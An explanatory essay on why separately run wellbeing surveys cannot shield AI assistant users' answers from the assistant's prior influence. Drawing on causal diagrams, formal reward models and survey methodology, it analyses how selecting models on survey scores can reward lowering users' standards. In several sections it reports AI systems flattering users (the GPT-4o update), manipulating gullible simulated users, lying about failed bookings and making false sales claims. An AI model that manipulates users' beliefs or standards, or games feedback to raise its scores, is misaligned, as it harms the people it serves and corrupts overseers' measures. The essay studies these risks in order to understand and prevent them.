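# Why an independent wellbeing survey cannot insulate respondents whom an AI system has already influenced

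## What a separately run wellbeing survey protects

Psychologists and national statistical offices have used wellbeing surveys for decades to find out how people feel and how their lives are going. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now want the same information about their users, who increasingly talk to these assistants about relationships, long-term goals and hard decisions.

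An assistant could ask users about their wellbeing at the end of a chat. In an independent survey channel, someone else runs the survey apart from the conversations, and the assistant doesn't write, deliver, schedule or see it. A developer might hire a polling firm that emails a sample of users three weeks later and keeps the answers on its own computers. This keeps the assistant away from the questionnaire, but it doesn't undo the effects of earlier conversations, which may have changed what respondents believe, what they expect and how they see themselves.

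### Why developers look beyond the thumbs-up

Developers shape an assistant's behaviour largely with judgements people make within moments of reading a reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes similar replies more likely. Users supply more judgements when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply.

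In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal, and that the combined changes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy (unjustified agreement and flattery). Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs, preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Users' approval was both a training signal and a test of the result, so the test was poorly suited to catching a bias in that signal. In another notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,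 the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

Researchers had already produced a worse version of the fault in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they repeatedly trained a model on its latest conversations with simulated users, labeled thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This training could produce models that manipulated users to win approval. The researchers attribute this to the imperfect feedback and expect other training methods to have the same result.

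Looking further ahead does not solve the problem if developers measure the wrong thing. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms that had optimised for clicks and likes moved on to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. Because people also come back out of addiction, retention is a poor measure of benefit, and a developer who wants to know how users are doing has to ask them or find out some other way.

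### The proposal for delayed surveys

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained to improve the user's long-term wellbeing. To find out whether such a mode works, providers would ask consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, but developers could later train on measures that researchers had validated. The intended outcomes include less regret, steady progress towards a person's goals and better relationships, none of which a developer can observe at the end of a chat. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly recommends taking a baseline before the period under study and asking repeated questions afterwards, partly to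 distinguish momentary relief from more durable change.

Anderson and colleagues consider the objections that follow-up answers may be sparse and biased, and that collecting them at scale may invite surveillance. They grant that measurement is difficult but reply that developers already optimise for engagement, which can itself shape people's lives over the long run and which nobody audits. Denton and colleagues add that long studies are hard to scale, and that researchers struggle to trace an outcome to one behaviour of a model when so much else affects a person's life. A further difficulty follows from Anderson and colleagues' own observation that a reply can shape a user's beliefs, decisions and reliance after the conversation ends, because the user then answers the delayed survey with those beliefs.

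At least one developer, Anthropic, already surveys its users over months. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), it questioned 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with usage records (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Wellbeing tended to be more closely associated with how people approached AI than with how much they used Claude. This association cannot show whether the use affected the wellbeing or the other way round.

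### What the surveys ask

Psychologists have built many questionnaires to measure wellbeing. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for AI researchers. It separates scales of how people think and feel about their lives overall from scales of growth, meaning and purpose, and it also covers measures of mental health and loneliness. Four kinds of question matter most here.

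| Kind of question | Sample item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation: an overall judgement of one's life | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." | Satisfaction With Life Scale |
| Momentary mood: how a person feels at the time of asking | "How happy do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?" | Short prompts, often on a phone |
| Sense of purpose | "To what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" | PERMA Profiler |
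| Symptom scale: several items on depression, anxiety, loneliness or similar | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things", over the last two weeks | PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire |

The Satisfaction With Life Scale dates from 1985 and has five statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The PERMA Profiler is named after positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and gives a separate score for each. Anderson and colleagues suggest both for evaluating assistants. A third common instrument, the World Health Organization's WHO-5, is harder to place in the table because all its items are positive, yet doctors often treat a low score as a reason to check for depression. Respondents say how often in the last two weeks they have, for example, "felt cheerful and in good spirits", and researchers convert the total of the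 five answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

Some of these questions take more work to answer than others. To report her current mood, a respondent has to notice a feeling and put a number on it. Saying how close her life is to her ideal requires an ideal, a view of her current life, and a judgement of the gap between them. Long conversations with an assistant could change any of these.

### What goes wrong when the assistant runs the survey

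If an assistant asked the survey questions itself, the crudest problem would be coaxing. Users feel some pressure to be nice when the assistant that just helped them asks for a score. If the developer also trained the assistant on the scores, any phrasing that happened to raise them would become more frequent, much as in the thumbs-up simulations.

An assistant can also bias the answers through timing, without persuading anyone. If it asks about wellbeing after comforting conversations but not after frustrating ones, it will record people's relief and miss their frustration.

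A separately run survey also protects the wording and order of the questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that the company's own AI interviewer held with Claude users in 159 countries. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, noted that the interview began with positive visions of AI and that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study, both of which Anthropic acknowledged. The interviews covered hopes and fears about AI and did not measure wellbeing, but they illustrate how easily a developer's assistant ends up as the interviewer. A question order that puts people in a hopeful frame of mind could also tilt a wellbeing score.

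An assistant in charge of the survey would also choose whom to ask, and could leave out users who had complained. An outside firm can draw its sample from the full list of users, but it cannot make them reply. In Anthropic's study, fewer than three in ten of the people who responded in March did so again in September. If those who were doing badly dropped out more often, the second round would overstate users' wellbeing, even with an independent firm running it.

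The last fault is that an assistant can misrecord a user's answers in its own favour when it summarises or scores them. Researchers are already interested in a variant in which a model skips the questionnaire and estimates a person's score on a scale from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues see promise in this but warn that, without proper validation, such estimates are only weak approximations. Another drawback here is that the assistant has helped to steer the conversation from which the estimate comes.

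An independent survey channel removes the assistant from all five. This is a substantial improvement over a button inside the chat window and costs a developer fairly little.

### When a chatbot fills in the form

Respondents can still undermine the survey's separation by using a chatbot to fill it in. If that chatbot is the assistant under study, it receives the questions and writes the answers.

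The most useful estimate of AI-written answers among respondents recruited with some care is 8%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They flagged AI-written answers from four of the 50 respondents recruited on Prolific, a platform where academics find paid participants. With so few respondents, the true share could be a good deal lower or higher. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace with a long record of poor data, they flagged the great majority.

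Other published figures measure different things. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that about a third of participants reported using language models to help with open-ended questions. That figure describes a habit across many surveys, and Stanford's business school notes that the other two-thirds said they had never done it. Researchers at Prolific, which sells access to respondents, looked for text that a human had probably not written and found far less than 8%, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). They used a detection tool that outsiders cannot examine.

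Most wellbeing items ask for a tick or a number, which changes the risk. The people Xu and Malkin flagged did much worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people pasted AI text into the open boxes and clicked through the rest themselves without paying attention. If so, careless clicking threatened a wellbeing scale more than AI authorship did, at least in 2025. Agents that can complete a whole survey alone in a web browser were not yet widely available then, and they are harder to catch. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026), existing detectors did little better than guessing when an agent imitated particular respondents from start to finish. The paper's own method did better by comparing several written answers from the same person, but it would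 have nothing to compare in a survey of five ticked boxes.

Survey firms can limit this leak. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in the Prolific group they had simply asked not to use AI, and a firm that doubts its online answers can telephone people instead.

### One user, from first conversation to survey

An honest respondent who fills in the form by hand presents a different problem. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. If she then answered a separately run wellbeing survey, that reassurance could already have shaped her answers.

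In early March a polling firm asks Helen how satisfied she is with her life, from 0 to 10, and she answers 5. A week later she tells her assistant about a man who takes two days to reply to messages. The assistant says he is probably just busy. She feels better, and she returns most evenings. Over six weeks the assistant's replies add up to an account of her life in which she is more patient than most people, long uncertainty is a normal stage of a relationship, and her friends, who are all marrying, have rushed. Nobody designed this account to raise a score, and the assistant does not know the survey exists. At the end of April the polling firm asks Helen again. She answers alone and sincerely, and gives a 7.

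The conversations may have done her good, so that she now sleeps through the night, has stopped checking her phone, and enjoys her evenings. In that case the assistant changed her answer by changing how her life goes or feels, which is the wellbeing route. Or perhaps she sleeps as badly as before and the man still takes two days to reply, but she has come to measure her life against a lower standard. In that case the assistant changed only how she judges her life, which is the reporting route.

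The polling firm records a 7 either way. Stricter secrecy would not help, because nothing leaked. A longer delay would help only if the influence faded, and Helen still talks to the assistant every evening. Clinical trial methodologists count a patient who reports her own symptoms as the assessor of the outcome. By that standard Helen is the assessor here, and she is not independent of the assistant, even though the firm is.

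The influence can also lower reported wellbeing. If the assistant had taught Helen to see her unease as anxiety, she might have reported more symptoms while feeling the same as she did in March. A developer therefore cannot correct for the assistant's effect on how people report their wellbeing by subtracting a point from everyone's score.

The risk grows at the second stage of the proposal, when developers train on the answers. This would be selection on scores, which means choosing or training a version of the assistant because its users gave higher survey scores. It would favour versions that improve users' lives, but also versions that lower users' standards. This could happen even if the assistant never saw the survey questions, because the developer reads the scores and decides which version to keep.

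## Theory: how influence on the respondent reaches a survey the assistant never sees

An assistant could affect three things that influence Helen's answer of 7: the questionnaire, her life, and the beliefs and standards by which she judges it. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. Here, arrows run from the assistant to each of the three things, and from each of them to the answer.

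An independent survey stops the assistant from influencing the questionnaire, but the assistant can still influence Helen's answers through its conversations with her. Those conversations can change her life, and so her wellbeing (the wellbeing route). They can also change her beliefs and standards, and so how she reports her wellbeing (the reporting route).

A person's life and beliefs also affect each other. If the assistant convinces Helen that she deserves a prompt reply, she may leave the man. If he leaves her, she may expect less of the next man. The two routes are therefore harder to separate in a real person than in theory.

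When the developer uses the answers to train the assistant or to choose between versions of it, the diagram gains an arrow from the answers back to the assistant. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies a rule for reading such diagrams, under which a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the system's choices, through that part, to the score that training maximises. If that score comes from a wellbeing survey, users' beliefs and standards lie on such a chain, whoever runs the survey. "Incentive" here means only that influencing users' standards would raise the score, and the assistant need not want anything or know what a survey is.

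### Two assistants and one survey

Suppose that people answer the life-satisfaction question by a simple rule:

answer = 6 + change in circumstances − change in expectations

All quantities are in points on the 0-to-10 scale. The minus sign is there because someone who comes to expect more of life will rate the same life lower.

Assistant P helps its users to sleep better and clear their debts. Their circumstances improve by 0.4, their expectations stay put, and they answer 6.4 on average. Assistant Q does nothing for its users' circumstances, but its conversations lower their expectations by 0.6, so they answer 6.6. A developer who compares the averages will prefer Q. (One could argue that expecting less is a benefit in itself, but the example assumes that it isn't.)

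Random assignment does not solve the problem. Contented people may have happened to choose Q, so the developer randomly assigns users to P, Q or no assistant. The group without an assistant answers 6.0 on average, and the trial finds that P raises answers by 0.4 and Q by 0.6. These are correct estimates of the combined effect on answers through both routes, but the developer wanted to know the effect through wellbeing alone.

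Anonymity removes the wish to please whoever is asking, but Q's users are not trying to please anyone. They report what they think.

A delay, as in Helen's case, shrinks Q's lead only if the influence fades. It could even widen the lead, because P's users may come to expect good sleep once they are used to it. If their expectations rise by 0.3, their answer falls to 6.1, although they sleep as well as before.

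A larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, Q's lead of 0.2 is a little over twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) with 1,000 users per assistant, and seven times its standard error with 10,000.

Q would still win if it worsened its users' circumstances by 0.1, because they would answer 6.5, which is more than P's users. The rule can also hide a benefit. Suppose a third assistant helps people recognise bad treatment at home and do something about it, which improves their circumstances by 0.5 and raises their expectations by the same amount. Its users answer 6.0, the same as people with no assistant.

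Real answers surely don't follow such a simple rule, and nobody can measure expectations in points, but the problem doesn't depend on those details. The survey yields one number that depends on two unknowns, circumstances and expectations. Measuring that number more precisely will not separate them, which requires further information about one or the other.

### What selection on scores rewards

Now suppose the developer gives each of twenty versions of an assistant to a different random group of users and keeps the one whose users report the highest life satisfaction. The versions differ in small habits, such as how often they tell people that a disappointment is normal. If one of these habits lowers expectations, the developer will tend to keep the version that has it, and later versions will inherit it.

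Suppose that the versions' effects through the wellbeing route and the reporting route vary independently, each along a bell curve. The share of the winner's lead that comes from the reporting route is then, on average, the variance of the reporting effects divided by the sum of the two variances. (The variance is the standard deviation squared.) If the standard deviation between versions is 0.1 point for the wellbeing route and 0.2 for the reporting route, that share is 0.04 divided by 0.05, or 80%, and only the other 20% of the lead would be real. These figures are invented, but reporting effects plausibly vary more, because an assistant works by talking, which changes people's expectations more readily than their salaries.

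Farquhar and colleagues ran a simulation in which selection of this kind changed users. Small neural networks recommended articles to ten types of user, and each network learned to predict what a user would click on. The researchers assumed that users become more interested in whatever topics they see. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best, and users' preferences drifted away from where they had started. When the researchers recalculated the score used for copying, so that a network gained nothing by changing preferences, the drift slowed and the networks' accuracy hardly suffered. Some drift remained, because even networks that recommended at random caused it. Selection therefore accounted for part of the change in this simulation.

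### A model in which the judge changes

A system that learns from people's judgements can raise its score by doing better or by changing the people who judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, which describes a system that acts in steps. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function that scores each step.

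Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states" that a person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, so the same person may score the same event well today and badly next month. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no single way of acting is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

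Their main example is Bob, who has ordinary views. At each step, a system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist until the system stops. Ordinary Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the content at −100. Converted Bob rates being shown the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. The total score therefore depends on whether it uses ordinary Bob's ratings or converted Bob's.

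| Number of steps | System always leaves Bob alone | Always shows the content; Bob scores each step as it happens | Always shows the content; Bob at the end scores every step | Always shows the content; Bob at the start scores every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |

If Bob scores each step as it happens, conversion lowers his score by 100 at the first step and raises it by 100 at every later one. The net effect is positive from the third step on, so a system that maximises the total over three or more steps will always convert him.

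Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this. It covers cases with two cognitive states, in which some action by the system moves the person from the original state to the new one for good. Suppose that the person in the new state would, in the long run, give a higher average score per step than the system could ever earn by leaving the original state alone. Then, over a long enough period, every way of acting that maximises the total score includes changing the person. However much the person objects at first, the objection is a one-off cost, and its weight shrinks as the steps add up. (Bob's case follows the same arithmetic but falls outside the theorem, because he returns to his old views when the system stops.)

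Lower standards can work the same way as Bob's new beliefs, because someone who has come to expect less will give every later month a higher score than they otherwise would.

### Who is answering a delayed survey?

Different wellbeing questions correspond to different columns of Bob's table. Asking users about their momentary mood throughout a month resembles Bob scoring each step as it happens. A survey that asks them after weeks of conversation whether they regret anything resembles Bob scoring everything at the end. A delayed life evaluation is similar, since only the later person does the scoring.

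Scoring by the final self restricts influence the least. Converting Bob now raises the score from the first step, because the evaluations of the earlier Bob, the only one who objected, no longer count. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as "carte blanche" for influence, since it ignores the person's earlier evaluations. They compare it to a thumbs-up given at the end for a whole conversation. A delayed survey differs only in collecting the rating some weeks after the last message.

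Judging a system over a longer period can help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns attention at once but leaves users disillusioned, so a system judged over a longer period learns to avoid it. Likewise, a system judged by a survey after several weeks would score worse for flattery that users had come to resent. But a longer period also gives slower kinds of influence time to take effect and be rewarded. A single chat is unlikely to change what Helen expects from a relationship, but six weeks of evening chats might. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive to influence people.

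### Holding people to an earlier self

A developer might instead ask Helen in March what a good life would be for her, and score the assistant in April by that description. Q would then get no credit for lowering her standards. This method is the last column of Bob's table, where conversion is never advantageous.

But the March standards may be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, a system that serves his initial self will keep him one, and will turn him back into one if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on Charlie's initial judgements would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

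Scoring by the initial self does not always remove the incentive to change someone either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that scores outcomes by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek, once a poet, rates every step at −10.

Another option is to use the standards the person would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary growth, but it requires guessing what standards Helen would have if she had never met the assistant. A comparison group can supply an average for people like her, provided someone measures their standards as well as their answers. This option also gives the assistant no credit for helping her judge better than she would have alone. It doesn't help Derek either, because without the system he would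 have gone on longing to be a poet, so the system would still push him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their most cautious proposal allows the system to act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. This rule lets the system act in the case of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, but it allows only inaction in Bob's case.

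These cases are invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at 100. Bob's case has the same scores, yet many people would approve of the nudge and not of the conspiracy content. No rule that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently, so someone has to decide on other grounds which changes in a person are improvements.

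### Finding out what people want without steering it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines a closely related problem, in which a system learns what it should aim for while pursuing that aim. It defines two properties that such learning should have. A learning process is "unriggable" if the goal the system should expect to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whatever the system does. It is "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the system's actions may uncover but cannot alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

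Their illustration is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy. The child may ask either the mother or the father.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child will even give up points to do so. If asking the mother takes away 1 point, the child still gets 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father.

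If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of banking is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this can matter a good deal. A coin toss decides which colour a system plays and whether its goal is a white win or a black win. Before the toss, the system can reverse which goal each result gives, but not which colour. The odds of either goal stay at one half, but the system does best by reversing the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

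Only when the parents always agree is the process uninfluenceable. Asking either of them then reveals something that was already settled.

An assistant whose developer trains it on Helen's survey answers is in the position of the child who knows that the parents disagree. Its conversations with Helen help determine whether she still has her March standards when she answers or has lower ones, which are easier to satisfy, as banking is.

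Armstrong and colleagues explain their proposed remedy with an envelope. If a system is told to maximise whatever goal someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write the goal itself. If the goal is whatever someone would have written had nobody switched the system on, the system again cannot influence it. For Helen, the first envelope holds the standards she had in March, and the third holds the standards she would have had without an assistant.

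An uninfluenceable learning process requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance because, as Armstrong and colleagues accept, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A wellbeing measure built this way would have to ignore anything Helen learned afterwards about what is good for her.

### Blocking one route and not the other

The assistant must be able to influence the score, because a measure it cannot affect cannot show a benefit. For example, the assistant cannot affect an answer the user gave before their first conversation, so that answer would be the same for P, for Q and for an assistant that did nothing. The developer needs a measure that responds when the assistant improves someone's life, but not when it only changes how they judge it.

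Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives have this form. The designer marks some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and that nobody can say with confidence what state it ought to be in. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. Training then scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have by default. If expectations are the delicate part, P's users count as 6.4, as before, and Q's users count as 6.0, because the calculation uses their old expectations.

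In a small test, a simulated agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long way earned 1 point and the short way earned 10, but a person stood on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushed them. An agent trained on a path-specific objective took the long way, because the scoring assumed that the person was still on the path and so gave no credit for clearing it. If the person ended up in the river by accident, this agent took the short way. An assistant trained like this could still adapt to a user's low expectations, but it would gain nothing by lowering them.

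To apply the method to wellbeing, a developer would need to know a lot:

- **The diagram itself.** Someone must decide what belongs to a person's life and what belongs to their beliefs and standards. Helen's unease while she waits for a reply could belong to either.
- **The default.** The calculation needs an estimate of how each user's expectations would have developed under some trusted alternative.
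- **The users' state of mind.** Expectations must be at least partly observable, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard for beliefs.
- **The size of the path-specific effect.** Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify it. A perfect randomised trial of Q would yield the total of 0.6 and leave the split between routes to further assumptions.

Even then, the method removes only the reward for influence. An assistant might still lower users' expectations as a side effect of soothing them, just as the random recommenders shifted users' tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They think stability is hard to prove, and suggest that political preferences might have it because they already withstand pressure from many sides. The standards of someone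 who confides in one assistant every evening may not be as robust.

The method also discards good influence along with bad. If an assistant talked a lonely man out of the false belief that nobody likes him, and he then made friends, the calculation would restore the false belief and give the assistant no credit for the friends.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that systems will influence people and propose to limit that influence. They would cap how far a user's preferences may move from a baseline at any one moment, and how much movement may add up over the whole period. If expectations counted as preferences, a cap of 0.3 would rule out Q. They also require that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow. An assistant that lowered people's expectations by misinforming them would violate this requirement.

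The scheme still needs a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say depends on context. For a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor. They concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course already involves something like addiction. They also require the person to endorse the outcome at the end of the period. This leaves the decision to the person as they are by then, although the caps limit how much they can have changed. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the size of the caps. Developers have yet to adopt such ideas widely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods still aim at fixed targets, and that personalised assistants likewise treat the preferences they currently infer as fixed.

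### Experiments with simulated users

Carroll also co-led the 2024 experiments reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested part of the theory on language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They had it act as a kind of therapist, make bookings, advise people who were considering something risky, and discuss politics. Within a few rounds of training on simulated thumbs-up ratings, it was encouraging users to take drugs and telling them that failed bookings had gone through. This required no planning, because training reinforced the random variations in the model's behavior that simulated users liked. The researchers then examined the highest-scoring version, as they expected a developer would.

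In one experiment, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users gullible and gave the model background information about each user. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users and to treat the rest properly. Surveys usually report averages, which such targeting would barely change. If an assistant moved the answers of 2% of its users by 3 points, the overall mean would shift by 0.06 points.

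The booking experiment produced something close to assistant Q. The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to cast doubt on whether the user should make the trip. A user who no longer wants to travel has less reason to complain about a missing ticket, and such replies were harder for the filter to recognise as harmful than outright lies.

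The experiments are limited as evidence about wellbeing surveys. Language models played all the users, and the ratings came within one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training on short ones. They blamed their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. At the time, though, the claim that training on outcomes weeks later would produce slow, subtle influence rested on theory.

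Later work found a similar pattern without singling out gullible users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences with varied personalities, then trained the models on the messages most of the audience preferred. They measured five kinds of misconduct, including false claims about products and disinformation. The rate rose in nine of the ten pairings of a model with a kind of misconduct, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the increases were large in proportion but small in absolute terms. For instance, the share of one model's sales pitches with false claims rose from about 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was the same model's disinformation on social media, which fell.

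El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on people. Participants saw pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This is modest evidence that what a model learns from simulated audiences can work on real ones. But participants chose on the spot, so the test cannot show whether the influence would have lasted until a survey weeks later.

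## Theory: when a changed answer is a real change in wellbeing

The comparison of assistants P and Q treated Q's lead as an error because Q only lowered its users' expectations. But people pay for help that changes how they judge their lives. A therapist may teach a perfectionist to stop holding herself to an impossible standard, and a frank talk with a friend can also change how someone sees the same life. A developer could therefore argue that the reporting route is another way of helping people, and that the survey correctly registered it. Carroll and colleagues, whose model predicts that systems will influence the people who score them, accept part of this argument. They write that beneficial influence may be the main point of a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

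Whether the developer is right about a particular user depends on what changed in that user, and on what wellbeing is.

### Three users with the same score

Suppose a polling firm surveys three users of the same AI assistant in March and again in April. Each rates their life satisfaction 5 the first time and 7 the second.

Maya used to lie awake most nights. The assistant helped her settle on a regular bedtime, and she now sleeps well and enjoys her days more.

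Tom feels the same as he did in March and thinks no differently about his life. He used to rate it a 5 and reserved scores above 6 for people with unusually fortunate lives. Then the assistant mentioned that most people in his country answer 7 or 8, and he now rates his life a 7.

Helen still sleeps badly and waits two days for a reply. But she no longer compares her relationship with her friends' marriages, and by her new standards her life is going fairly well.

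A response shift is a change in what a person's answers mean, and both Tom and Helen had one. Statistical methods can sometimes detect such a shift, but they can't settle whether Helen is better off. Tom isn't, because only his use of a number changed. Whether Maya and Helen are better off depends on the theory of wellbeing.

| Theory | What wellbeing consists in | Maya | Helen |
|---|---|---|---|
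| Hedonism | The balance of pleasure over pain | Better off | Better off only if her new judgement makes her feel better |
| Desire theories | Getting what one wants | Better off, because she wanted to sleep | Depends on which of her desires count |
| Life satisfaction theory | Judging one's own life to be going well | Better off | Better off, if her judgement meets certain conditions |
| Objective list theories | Having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship | Better off if the list includes pleasure or health | No better off, and possibly worse |

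### Pleasure and desire

A hedonist would say that Helen gained at most a little wellbeing, less than her two extra points suggest. Her new judgement of her life may come with a pleasant feeling. Plant (2025) notes in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that the judgement and the feeling could be separate in theory but seem inseparable in practice. But a hedonist would count that feeling as only one pleasant state among many, and would say the developer should have asked about momentary mood throughout the day.

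Hedonists hold that a pleasant feeling adds to wellbeing wherever it comes from. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they most valued, without their knowing they were attached to it. He thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, and many readers agree. If an assistant kept Helen cheerful with a false story about the man, a hedonist would have to say that it was doing her good for as long as she believed it, and a mood survey would record her as doing well.

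Desire theorists can object that Helen wants a man who cares for her, not just the belief that she has one. But an assistant can also change what she wants, which is a problem for their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recounts a case from Derek Parfit in which a free, always available drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for it every morning. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, starting the drug seems to raise it. By the same reasoning, an assistant could seem to raise Helen's wellbeing by making her want its company every evening and then providing it.

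Some desire theorists reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, such as the wish not to become an addict. Others count only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts. An orphan who grew up in a monastery may choose to stay because he doesn't know what life as a cook or a gardener is like, so his choice is weak evidence of what is best for him. If Helen learned how such relationships usually turn out and remained content, this informed-desire view would support the assistant. Some philosophers doubt that information is enough because of John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

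### Goods that don't depend on approval

On an objective list theory, the assistant may have harmed Helen while raising her score. If she now thinks her friends rushed into marriage and sees less of them, she has lost some friendship. If the man isn't really busy, she has also lost some knowledge.

Critics find such theories elitist, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting the goods on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them. Suppose the conversations had led Helen to enjoy friendships she had been taking for granted. Her circumstances would be the same as in March, but on the hybrid theory she would be better off.

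### When the judgement is the wellbeing

The developer's argument is strongest if wellbeing is life satisfaction. The philosopher Wayne Sumner developed the leading version of this theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). Hawkins explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that happiness, for Sumner, combines a feeling of fulfilment with a judgement that one's life measures up to one's own "standards or expectations". Someone can therefore become happier because her life improves or because her standards change.

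The earlier rule, answer = 6 + change in circumstances − change in expectations, then roughly describes wellbeing itself, not only survey answers. Q's users, whose expectations fell by 0.6, may really be 0.6 better off. In Helen's case, the wellbeing route and the reporting route partly coincide, because the assistant changed how she judges her life and that judgement is a large part of her wellbeing. No instrument could separate the two effects, because there is no further fact behind her judgement to detect. Only Tom's answer is still an error.

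Many users of life satisfaction surveys accept something like this view. Plant describes life satisfaction as the frontrunner among wellbeing measures and the main one the UK Treasury uses to appraise policies by their effect on wellbeing. Its supporters like it largely because it lets people judge their own lives. A developer who picked the measure for that reason could hardly dismiss Helen's 7 on the grounds that she had judged her life by the wrong standards.

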